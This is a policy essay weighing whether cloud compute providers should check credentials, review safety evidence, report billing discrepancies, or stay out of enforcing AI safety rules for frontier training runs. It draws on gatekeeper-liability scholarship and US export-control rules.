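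A narrowly worded credential does not show what the customer is doing. Suppose the issuer approved a coding assistant and the developer secretly trained a model on virology papers instead. The account, site, dates and chip-hours would all match the credential. Defenders of credential-only checks would reply that a provider reviewing the safety case before the run would have read the same false plan. Catching the switch takes someone who can look inside the run, and a government inspector is a better candidate for that than a cloud company. I see no obvious gap in that reply for secret changes, but some departures from the credential are visible from outside. If the developer had permission only to train a model and the cluster started exchanging heavy traffic with the public internet, the provider might notice. A pure credential check would not require it to tell anyone.

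Others object to licensing itself. In *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, GeekWire observed that Smith's approach could insulate established companies from competition, and noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance. Microsoft does have an interest here, since it could meet demanding data-center standards more easily than a small cloud company. But a government can require credential checks without licensing data centers. Querying a register costs little, whereas a duty to review safety evidence would favor companies that can afford a large staff of specialists. The complaint that developer licenses protect established AI companies is harder to answer, and it applies whether or not providers do the checking.

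A careless issuer would be a more serious problem, because every provider would repeat its mistakes. Defenders of this approach have to concede this and can reply only that improving one issuer is easier than making every provider an expert. That reply assumes that somebody can issue a credential worth trusting.

The most awkward objection is that the safe harbor may reward a provider for ignoring signs of fraud. One of the provider's engineers might hear from a friend at the developer that the interim test results were doctored. If knowing about fraud ends the provider's protection, its managers are better off not hearing about it from her. If it doesn't, the provider can keep supplying chips to a customer it knows is cheating.

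Defenders could treat what the engineer knows as known to the company and protect her if she reports it. Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme for cases in which provider and developer are closely linked, and a legislature could extend it to all providers. Defenders object to making the provider liable for everything it should have suspected. A provider facing that liability would refuse customers at the slightest doubt, and the good classifier in the earlier example raised about 50 false alarms for every 9 or 10 correct ones. This is a strong argument against punishing providers for failing to be suspicious, but a much weaker one for letting a provider stay silent when its own records show that a customer has gone beyond what the credential allows.

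## The case for making providers review the safety evidence

The best-known proposals for compute providers, from Heim and colleagues, Egan and Heim, and Microsoft, would all have providers check something, but none would have a provider read a complete safety case and decide whether it is adequate. The argument for such a review has to draw mainly on legal theory about gatekeepers and on other industries in which governments make large companies police their business partners. A US federal draft rule and a California bill, both from 2024, also went part of the way toward it.

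The first argument for making providers review the safety evidence is that a provider that only checks a register of credentials cannot correct the issuer's mistakes. If no one issues credentials, the provider has nothing to check.

### When one company should answer for another

Legal scholars have argued for decades about when the law should hold parties liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly benefited from, but might have prevented. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set four conditions for imposing this liability, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*: (1) practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct; (2) the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct; (3) the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and (4) the law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable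 cost.

Frontier AI arguably meets the condition about penalties, because a developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic could never pay for the damage. It also seems to meet the condition about incentives, since a provider earns money from every chip-hour and would normally bear little of the harm. Whether it meets the condition about reliability is less certain. A developer that the three big cloud companies all refused would struggle to find 30,000 chips, but one with its own data center wouldn't need those companies. The case for substantive review is weakest on cost, because the provider would have to acquire access and skill it now lacks.

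Kraakman also distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client's conduct over a long, close relationship. A credential check makes the provider a bouncer, whereas substantive review would make it a chaperone. As Zittrain points out, lawyers and accountants can act as chaperones because they come to know their clients' businesses and because their profession requires them to know the rules. Cloud companies, by design, know very little about their customers' work.

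*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American agencies have turned some of the world's largest companies into enforcers. Facebook has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, and American Express has to monitor its outside debt collectors and call centers. BP has to monitor the operators of offshore oil platforms, and Pfizer its suppliers and laboratories. These companies must write contracts that let them inspect their partners, and must pressure or punish partners that break the rules. If the law required a similar clause in cloud contracts, providers could get access to developers' safety evidence without anyone breaking encryption.

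Van Loo thinks such companies can be stronger enforcers than auditors. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another auditor. Enron's executives and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, disguised hundreds of millions of dollars in losses as a multibillion-dollar profit. Pfizer is in a better position because its suppliers depend on it for business. A compute provider is somewhere in between, because the developer pays it, as Enron paid Andersen, but also needs chips that few other companies can supply.

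The comparison with Pfizer is limited because Pfizer knows how to make drugs and holds its suppliers to Food and Drug Administration guidelines. A provider judging an argument about biological weapons would be working outside its expertise and without a similarly settled standard. Van Loo considers the whole model too new and too little studied to endorse, and warns that a badly designed version would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

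### What a second judgment could add

Suppose 100 unsafe developers apply for credentials and the issuer wrongly approves 10 of them. A provider that only checks the register will serve all 10. If the provider also reviews the evidence and catches 80% of those 10, it will serve only 2. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a business deal as an "interlocking web of protection" against fraud. Pharmacists provide a similar second check when they question a doctor's prescription.

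However, the provider would catch eight of the ten only if its mistakes were independent of the issuer's. The developers that got past the issuer are probably the hardest to detect, and the provider would be reading the same documents and perhaps relying on the same tests. If it caught only two of the ten, the other eight would still get their chips. It would also refuse some safe developers that the issuer had approved. A second review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the issuer doesn't, such as how well the provider's data center would resist a theft.

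Developers could still shop around for a lenient provider. Van Loo says a seller of securities can similarly try another auditor unless the first has to disclose its findings. The law could require providers to tell each other about refusals, but then a single wrong refusal might shut a developer out everywhere.

The case for substantive review is stronger while no one can issue credentials. If the law in the example took effect during that time, a credential check would force providers to refuse every frontier run. If the legislature instead suspended the requirement until an issuer was ready, providers would let all of those runs proceed. Providers could review the safety evidence themselves until an issuer opened.

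Provider review could make up for a regulator's shortage of competent reviewers only if providers found such people themselves, and the regulator would then have to compete with cloud companies to hire them. A few providers may already employ such people, but those providers are the developer's rivals. A provider could instead pay an independent testing firm, much as a regulator might require an oil company to get certification from an accredited inspector. The testing firm would then make the safety judgment, and the provider would only check for a certificate, as it would check a credential, except that a private firm would issue it. The main difference is that the provider would be liable if it chose a bad firm.

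### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule on foreign customers' training runs came closer than S.B. 1047 to requiring providers to judge a model themselves. Its reporting duty applied only to models that met certain technical conditions and could also "aid or automate" parts of a malicious cyber operation. Lu lists social engineering, denial-of-service attacks and the generation of misinformation among the draft's examples.

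The draft left much of the question about capabilities to the provider. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that analyzed the draft while it was pending, each provider would have had to tell the department what tools it used to detect such runs, and what criteria and method it used to decide that a model carried the risk. So the provider would have reported its own standard to the department instead of applying one the department had written. Lu notes, however, that the Secretary of Commerce would have had authority over how a model qualified as capable.

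The provider would also have had to keep its judgment up to date. According to Gilbert + Tobin, it might at first consider a model harmless and then change its mind during training, because the customer had altered the model or the provider had come to understand it better. It would then have had to report the run, even if the customer had good intentions and safeguards against misuse, because only the model's underlying capabilities counted.

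Gilbert + Tobin thought this definition would catch most large language models. If so, a cautious provider could have skipped the analysis and reported every foreign run that met the technical conditions. Officials would have had a useful record of who was training large models, but no information about which were dangerous.

In addition to its reporting requirements, the draft would have required a provider to drop a foreign reseller if keeping it increased the risk of malicious use. Gilbert + Tobin doubted that providers could easily turn such "highly qualitative judgments" into contracts and procedures. But the Secretary would have decided whether to ban particular foreign customers or whole countries, and providers would only have carried out those bans.

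Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to take effect within the year, largely unchanged. Lu still called it a draft in fall 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order behind its reporting duty. The draft was also partly based on an order from Trump's first term that called for identity checks by cloud providers, and those checks were still unsettled in 2026.

### California's S.B. 1047

California's S.B. 1047 would have required providers to judge much less. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and its safety duties fell mainly on the developers of "covered models". In the final version, these were chiefly models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. When a customer sought enough compute to train one, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to collect identity and payment details, ask about the customer's business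 purpose, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

Much of that assessment is arithmetic. The 30,000-chip order comes to slightly more than 10²⁶ operations and, at the assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs $144 million. The provider would mainly have had to find out whether the developer planned one large model or several small ones. The bill left the provider to decide what evidence of intent was good enough, and a customer could lie. But the provider would not have had to decide whether the model was safe, and the cluster provisions did not tell it to refuse a developer with poor safety plans. S.B. 1047 is therefore a poor precedent for making providers assess safety, though a reasonable one for making them assess a customer's training plans.

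The duties never took effect because of Newsom's veto, and S.B. 53, which California adopted later, left them out.

### Liability without skill

Supporters of substantive review can answer the complaint that providers lack expertise by pointing out that liability would give them a reason to acquire it. Suppose a contract earns the provider $200 million, and the provider will owe $10 billion if the customer turns out to be unsafe. These are invented figures. The provider breaks even when the chance that the customer is unsafe is

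$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%.

A provider with no skill at judging safety knows only how common unsafe customers are. If 1% are unsafe, its expected liability on each contract is $100 million, so it serves everyone, including the unsafe 1%. If 3% are unsafe, its expected liability is $300 million, so it refuses everyone, including the 97% who are safe. In both cases, the threat of liability does not help it tell safe customers from unsafe ones. Some banks have reacted to similar threats by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers.

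Now suppose the provider hires reviewers who flag 80% of unsafe customers but also wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. If 1% of customers are unsafe, the chance that a flagged customer is unsafe is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.008 ÷ 0.206 ≈ 3.9%.

That is above the break-even point of 2%, so the provider refuses flagged customers. It serves everyone else, because an unflagged customer has only a 0.25% chance of being unsafe.

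| | 1% of customers unsafe | 3% of customers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Without reviewers | Serves everyone | Refuses everyone |
| Average result per customer | $100 million | $0 |
| Chance that a flagged customer is unsafe | 3.9% | 11.0% |
| Chance that an unflagged customer is unsafe | 0.25% | 0.77% |
| With reviewers | Refuses only flagged customers | Refuses only flagged customers |
| Average result per customer, before paying reviewers | $139 million | $96 million |

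The reviewers are worth about $39 million per customer if 1% of customers are unsafe, and $96 million if 3% are. That would pay for many biologists and testers, so providers could have a very strong incentive to learn to review safety evidence.

But the value of review depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose they flag 55% of unsafe customers and 45% of safe ones, which is only slightly better than chance. If 1% of customers are unsafe, a flagged customer has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe, and the provider still serves it. If 3% are unsafe, even an unflagged customer has a 2.5% chance, and the provider refuses it. In both cases the review doesn't change the provider's decisions, so paying for it would waste money. The experiments on power and chip readings don't support the 80% and 20% figures, because they tested only whether someone could recognize training.

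Even good reviewers would turn away many safe developers. If 10 of 1,000 customers were unsafe, the provider would refuse 206, of whom 198 were safe. It would count its own lost income but not the developers' losses, which Kraakman's framework includes as costs to innocent third parties.

A provider without skill could also raise its prices. If 3% of customers were unsafe, it could cover its expected liability by charging more than $300 million. Hamdani warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) that such increases may drive out only the law-abiding clients. If half the safe customers left and all the unsafe ones stayed, the unsafe share would rise to 5.8%, and the provider would have to charge about $583 million. Hamdani also recognizes that greater liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. The outcome therefore depends on whether providers can monitor safety well and cheaply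 enough to make monitoring worthwhile.

Liability works less well on small companies. A provider worth $1 billion cannot pay $10 billion, so its break-even point is 20% rather than 2%, and it would serve everyone even if 3% of customers were unsafe. Unless the law made small providers carry insurance, developers that large providers had refused could go to small ones.

The rule also has to apply to providers that choose not to review the safety evidence. If only the providers that reviewed it were liable for missing something, the safest business strategy would be to offer strong encryption and ask customers no questions. Online services that carried their users' messages faced a similar incentive after two defamation cases in the 1990s, which Zittrain recounts. CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it was a passive conduit. Another court held Prodigy to a publisher's stricter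 standard because it screened messages, and acknowledged that the company might prefer to become more passive in future. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996.

A court would still need to tell a careful review from a careless one, and judges are no better placed than cloud companies to assess a virology test. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, an article on securities fraud, proposes a way to avoid that problem. Gatekeepers would be liable however careful they had been, but could limit their liability to an agreed and disclosed percentage of the damages. If the provider in the example accepted 50%, it would owe $5 billion. With 3% of customers unsafe, it would no longer refuse everyone, and good reviewers would still be worth about $76 million per customer. With 1% unsafe, though, it would serve even flagged customers, because its expected liability of $194 million would be slightly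 less than the $200 million it earned. A sensible percentage therefore depends on how common unsafe developers are, which nobody knows.

A government could avoid these difficulties by making only the developer liable. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) accepts gatekeeper liability only where combining it with the liability of the individuals and companies responsible deters corporate wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. The best argument for making compute providers liable too is that Google or Amazon could pay $10 billion in damages and a start-up could not. But if a provider can't tell which start-ups are dangerous, making it liable will do more to compensate victims than to prevent harm.

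### Whether the government can compel an opinion

In the United States, a duty to report on a customer's safety might also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Lu explains that courts judge compelled commercial disclosures more leniently if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not unduly burdensome. Compute records would probably qualify, because providers already collect them.

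Lu argues that a court might treat a report on whether a model could serve malicious purposes as an opinion and apply stricter scrutiny. To write the report, the provider might have to decide what the model is for, which activities count as malicious and whether the model is capable of them. The provider often could not be certain, particularly if the customer had encrypted its data. Lu cites a 2023 appeals court decision that calling a product carcinogenic remains controversial without strong scientific consensus. Saying that a model could help hackers might be just as controversial while experts disagree about how to test for that ability. New systems for inspecting encrypted data would add to the provider's burden.

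Lu reports that several appeals courts accept any legitimate state interest as a reason for compelling factual disclosures. National security should easily qualify, so a defender of substantive review could cite these rulings. But they help only if the disclosure is factual, so they do not answer the main objection.

Legislators could also ask providers for facts instead of opinions. One appeals court that Lu cites asked whether a disclosure contained only information supported by facts and "conclusions driven by those facts". A provider could safely report a model's score on a named test, but that would be a clerical check rather than a review, as would comparing the score with a pass mark set in advance.

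Even under stricter scrutiny, the duty could survive if the government showed that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu expects that a general requirement to build decryption tools would fail this test because it would affect all users' accounts. A duty covering a handful of frontier runs a year would be much narrower, although a court might still ask why the government's own experts could not do the review.

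A contract clause that let the provider inspect safety evidence might help with the separate constitutional limits on searches, by showing that the developer consented. Lu argues that a provider with no independent reason to monitor its customers may count as a government agent, in which case those limits would apply. Courts disagree on whether accepting a company's terms of service amounts to consent, and much depends on how clear the terms are and whether the customer understood them. A developer negotiating a $200 million contract has presumably read it, but if the law required the same clause in every large compute contract, the developer could argue that it had no real choice.

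Lu's First Amendment argument concerns reports, so a legislature might try to avoid it by making providers refuse unsafe customers without telling anyone why, since refusing to rent out chips looks more like conduct than speech. But a developer given no reasons would not know what to fix or how to appeal, and the regulator would not learn what the provider had found.

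## The case for a credential check plus a duty to report visible discrepancies

Under this middle position, the provider checks the credential and must report facts it can see that contradict it, but never judges whether a system is safe. For example, if a customer uses twice the compute its credential allows, the provider can tell the issuer what the credential permits and what its own records show. The issuer can then work out why they differ.

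If providers only had to check credentials, they could keep quiet about a customer whose usage doesn't match its official approval. Substantive review would require them to make judgments they aren't equipped to make. Reporting billing figures avoids both problems, because the provider already has the figures and doesn't have to interpret them. Heim and colleagues suggested a similar comparison, but between a customer's usage and its own plan.

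### What would trigger a report

The law would have to list the triggers, because a duty to report "anything suspicious" would again require the provider to use its own judgment. A provider could detect five candidate triggers from its ordinary records. The time limits in the table are invented.

| Trigger | What the provider compares | What happens to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above the ceiling | Chips and hours ordered or billed, against the credential | Continues up to the ceiling, then pauses unless the issuer raises it |
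| Unapproved site | Location of the machines, against the sites listed | Moves to an approved site or pauses within 72 hours |
| Different user behind the account | Logins, payments and contracts, against the holder's name | Continues until the issuer decides |
| Lapsed approval | Today's date, against the register | Pauses, unless the developer applied for renewal on time |
| Refusal to answer | The customer's reply, against a written question about the other four triggers | No new chips, and a pause after seven days |

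The ceiling and the expiry date are the easiest to check. The provider chooses where the machines run, so an unapproved site will often be its own mistake, although a customer might shift work to a second data center connected to the first. The user's identity is much harder to check. If another company's staff log in every day and that company pays the bills, the credential holder may be fronting for that company or may have hired it as a contractor. The provider should report what it has seen and let the issuer find out which is true.

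### Who decides, and whether the chips keep running

The report would contain what the credential allows, what the records show, when the provider noticed the difference and what the customer said about it. The provider would normally ask the customer first, because many mismatches will be clerical, such as a subsidiary's name missing from the credential. If someone may be hiding behind the account, the provider should report to the issuer before asking the customer, since a question would warn that person.

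The issuer then decides how to respond. It might correct the register, extend the approval or order a pause, and it has powers the provider lacks, such as demanding the developer's internal logs.

Whether the provider continues service in the meantime should depend on how clear the contradiction is. If an approval has expired, the provider has no authority to keep supplying chips, and waiting for the issuer would give the developer compute that nobody approved. But a customer may have done nothing wrong if an unfamiliar name appears on an invoice, and stopping 50,000 chips would cost about $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. A developer can resume a paused run from a checkpoint, so pausing by mistake mainly wastes money and time, while continuing by mistake could let the developer finish a model it had no permission to train.

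The provider would keep its safe harbor if it reported every listed discrepancy promptly, say within two days of it appearing in the records. It would not be liable for failing to notice anything else, and a rumor that the developer had doctored its test results would still not oblige it to act. Defenders of the middle position accept that gap, partly because banks with a general duty to report anything suspicious have tended to report far too much.

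### An order that doesn't fit its approval

Suppose an approval covers 10²⁶ operations, and the provider bills the developer for 50,000 H100 chips for 120 days. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The most the developer could have computed is therefore

50,000 × 120 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is only an upper limit. At 34% utilization the total is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is 74% above the approved amount. The total would stay within that amount only if utilization averaged less than 19.5%, which is possible if many of the chips stood idle. The approved run may also have used only some of the chips while the rest did other work. But the order costs $288 million at the assumed price, and few companies would pay that much for chips they barely used.

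These assumptions also correct an earlier figure. In the example from Heim and colleagues, 60,000 H100s take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilization, but with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough. If the 30,000 chips in the original order are H100s, that order comes to about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 34% utilization rather than 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is still below the limit, but not by much.

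The provider should report the mismatch when it accepts the order rather than wait for the final bill, because it can already see that 120 days is too long for the approval. At full utilization, 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, and at 34% utilization they would take 69. The provider can therefore safely supply the chips for the first 23 days whatever the developer does with them. If the regulator has told providers to assume 34%, the provider pauses the run on day 69 unless the issuer has replied, which gives the issuer more than two months. If the developer shows from its own measurements that the chips are averaging only 25%, the issuer could let the run continue until day 94.

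The provider reports that usage doesn't match the approval, without claiming that the model is dangerous. The developer may have enlarged the run without permission, started a second project on the same account, or made a mistake in its application. A developer that trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not trigger a report, because its usage would match its approval.

### The American remote-access rule

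No government has tried this design for AI safety. The closest working example is the US export-control rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS itself had allowed such rentals by advising in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them elsewhere.

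The rule works mainly through the sale of chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too. If a data center starts providing more than that amount to such companies after the sale, its operator needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

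The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, are enough to reach the threshold. At 34% utilization, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training.

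The threshold measures the capacity a data center makes available, so it is easier to check than a limit measured in operations, which would require estimating how hard the chips are working. How to count that capacity is still open to dispute. Operators must count capacity across "linked" data centers that share work, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether they must add together the capacity they provide to separate restricted customers. An operator renting 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be well under the threshold if it counted them separately but well over if it added them together.

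BIS expects the seller to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller may also have to ask whom those customers are working for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the data center can count as serving the Chinese company too.

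A seller can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Under the rule, a data center's refusal or inability to answer is a red flag, and the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. This removes much of the incentive for willful ignorance that weakens a pure credential check.

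Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold may continue for 90 days. To continue after February 17, 2027, they must have a licence by then, not just a pending application, so a lawful service could have to stop if BIS is slow to process its application. The rule also grants the 90 days to data centers providing a "significant volume" of compute but doesn't define the phrase, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had been more lenient in May, when it issued guidance that let bona fide operators keep using their chips "until further notice".

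BIS now maintains that an older rule already required a licence for chips going to a data center where a restricted company used more than half the compute. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. An operator applying for a licence may therefore have to describe a past violation, by itself or its supplier, that neither recognized at the time.

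None of these checks concerns safety. A data center in Norway would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned company training a harmless translation model, while an American company could train a far more dangerous model in Texas, where the data-center control does not apply. The rule still shows that a government can base a duty on compute and ownership and attach consequences to a refusal to answer. It had been in force for less than two weeks when the latest of these analyses appeared, too short a time to show whether companies can carry out the duty.

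### Lists for chip designers, but not for data centers

The same rule tightened the checks that chip factories must make on chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had made factories presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-center chips. An April 2026 Federal Register notice describes three ways to overcome that presumption. The factory could rely on a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer that met published criteria.

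In November BIS narrowed these options. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or one of several other groups of countries, the designer itself must generally be approved or authorized. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), factories and packagers can no longer rely as widely on statements about the finished chip's characteristics. For these designers, looking up an official status has largely replaced a technical check.

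That is simpler for the factory, but the outcome depends on which designers can get authorized status. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A factory would still need a licence to ship an Israeli designer's chip even if it knew the chip was harmless.

For data centers, BIS instead shifted vetting to sellers. In 2024 it created an official approval for data centers, granted only after a review that could cover their customers and technology safeguards (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The November rule abolished that approval, although a more general program for approved buyers survives. Most sellers must now examine each data center's customer checks themselves. The middle position would spare them much of this work by having the credential's issuer do the vetting and asking the seller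 only to report facts that contradict the issuer's findings.

### Industry's response

Much of the early published reaction comes from law firms advising the affected companies. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate chip rentals. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity before comments close on January 19, 2027.

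Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to comply by tracking the compute they allocate to each group of related customers and writing audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts. A compute provider enforcing AI safety credentials would need much the same records and clauses.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, announced on November 30 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to install its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets operators show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia plans to apply the remote-access rule worldwide. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia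 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for operators that fail to comply. The software covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, about as many as two orders like the one in the example.

Nvidia had started with a milder requirement. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll in the tracking system to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

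TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Nvidia may also be asking who the users are. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment, so this is less certain than its public announcement. If the report is right, neoclouds have a strong reason to comply, because they can't easily get the chips elsewhere. But Nvidia would also learn a lot about its customers' businesses, which is a good reason to send discrepancy reports to a public issuer instead of a supplier.

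### Whether red flags stay factual

The number of export-control red flags has grown. A December 2024 rule added eight, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In September 2025, another BIS rule extended some restrictions on named companies to any company they owned at least half of. That test is numerical, though applying it can take a lot of research. The same rule created a red flag for companies with a large minority owner, shared directors or "other indicia of control", as Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) describes. For this red flag, an exporter has to judge whether, for example, two shared directors amount to control.

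According to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025), the rule required an exporter to apply for a licence if it couldn't determine who owned a customer. BIS soon suspended the rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The remote-access rule has now raised questions of ownership and control again for data-center customers.

The rule also adds some harder questions. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists one for operators that can't be answered from an invoice, which is who "ultimately benefits" from a customer's computing. The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only to recommend products or content, provided the supplier files a report. To rely on this exemption, someone has to make a fairly easy judgment about the AI system itself, deciding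 what it was designed for and whether it generates anything new.

Red flags therefore tend to expand until they require judgment. In export control, they have mostly stayed within questions of ownership and use that a lawyer can investigate from documents, and none requires scientific expertise, such as virology. An AI safety rule would face more pressure to expand because the credential itself concerns safety. After a flag for the wrong user, a legislature might add one for work that seems inconsistent with the approved purpose, and then one for signs of inadequate safeguards, which would have the provider reviewing safety evidence.

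A closed list would help, particularly if the regulator could add to it only after public consultation. The list could be limited to triggers on which two clerks with the same records would give the same answer, which would allow billing above the ceiling but exclude "inadequate safeguards". For suspicions that need judgment, direct notice would work better than another red flag. Under the November rule, BIS can notify a company that particular chips need a licence because of an unacceptable risk. An AI safety issuer could itself investigate the developer and then tell the provider what to do.

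The treatment of refusals would need the most care. Under the November rule, a data center that cannot answer a question raises the same red flag as one that refuses to. This is reasonable for questions about ownership, since a data center can insist on knowing who its customers are. But a provider that sells confidential computing cannot say what its customers' models do. If that inability counted as a red flag, the provider would have to stop offering the encryption or drop the customer. A safety rule should therefore limit the provider to questions that can be answered from identity, billing and location records, and should not count it as a refusal when a developer declines to show the provider a safety case.

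## The case against using compute providers as enforcers

The fourth position would leave compute providers out of enforcement. The regulator would demand safety evidence from the developer, inspect its offices, fine it for breaking the rules and, if necessary, order it to stop training. The provider would rent out its 30,000 chips as it does now. Supporters of this position can accept that a cloud company could read a register correctly, but still doubt that it would act on what it read if the customer were a business partner, a rival or another part of the same company.

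### Providers with a stake in their customers

Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. These cloud companies had also invested in their partners, so they stood to profit from the models as well as the chips. Competition authorities in the US and the UK were already looking into such relationships.

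The contracts have since become much larger. An opinion piece in Common Dreams that urges Congress to delay Anthropic's stock market listing cites reports from 2026 that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. Spread evenly, that is about $52 billion a year, or 360 times the price of the $144 million order in the example. A provider with a tenth of that business would earn about $5 billion a year from Anthropic. It would be very reluctant to lose such a customer, even though it could easily afford to lose a single $144 million order.

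Owning shares in the developer adds to the provider's conflict of interest. Suppose the provider owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and stopping the run would reduce the developer's value by 5%. The provider would lose $2.5 billion on its shares, far more than it would lose on the order.

About 80% of Anthropic's commitments are reportedly non-cancellable, which makes the incentives harder to predict. If a developer has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, a government-ordered pause may cost the provider nothing. But if the provider decides on its own to withhold the chips, the developer will argue that it owes nothing for them, so the provider would do better to wait for someone else to act. Common Dreams proposes that a federal licence include a power to pause training that no such contract can override. A legislature would still have to decide who pays for the idle chips.

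The most neutral providers are also likely to be the least skilled, because a small cloud company with no AI laboratory and no shares in its customers probably employs nobody who can assess a safety case. This trade-off is a serious problem if providers must judge safety cases themselves, since a biased judgment could pass for an honest one. It matters much less if they only check credentials, because the issuer can compare what the provider did with the register.

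### When the developer owns the data center

Some developers don't need an outside provider. Heim and colleagues name Meta as a company that mainly supplies compute to itself. If Meta placed the order in the example, one department would be asking another for chips, with both under the same chief executive.

Billing records are reliable mainly because the customer doesn't write them, and this safeguard is weaker when a company supplies its own compute. There may be no bill, and the people who keep the usage records may work for the people who want the run to continue. The company's compute department could still query the official register, but nobody outside would know if it ignored a "no".

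A regulator would therefore have to inspect these companies itself. Once it had the staff and legal powers to do that, it could also inspect developers that rent their chips. On this view, provider enforcement is least useful for the frontier companies that most need watching, and unnecessary for the rest.

### When a provider's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. A company can look through files on its own machines for its own purposes and tell the police what it finds. Lu argues that a law on compute monitoring could make the company an agent of the government, in which case the amendment would limit its searches too.

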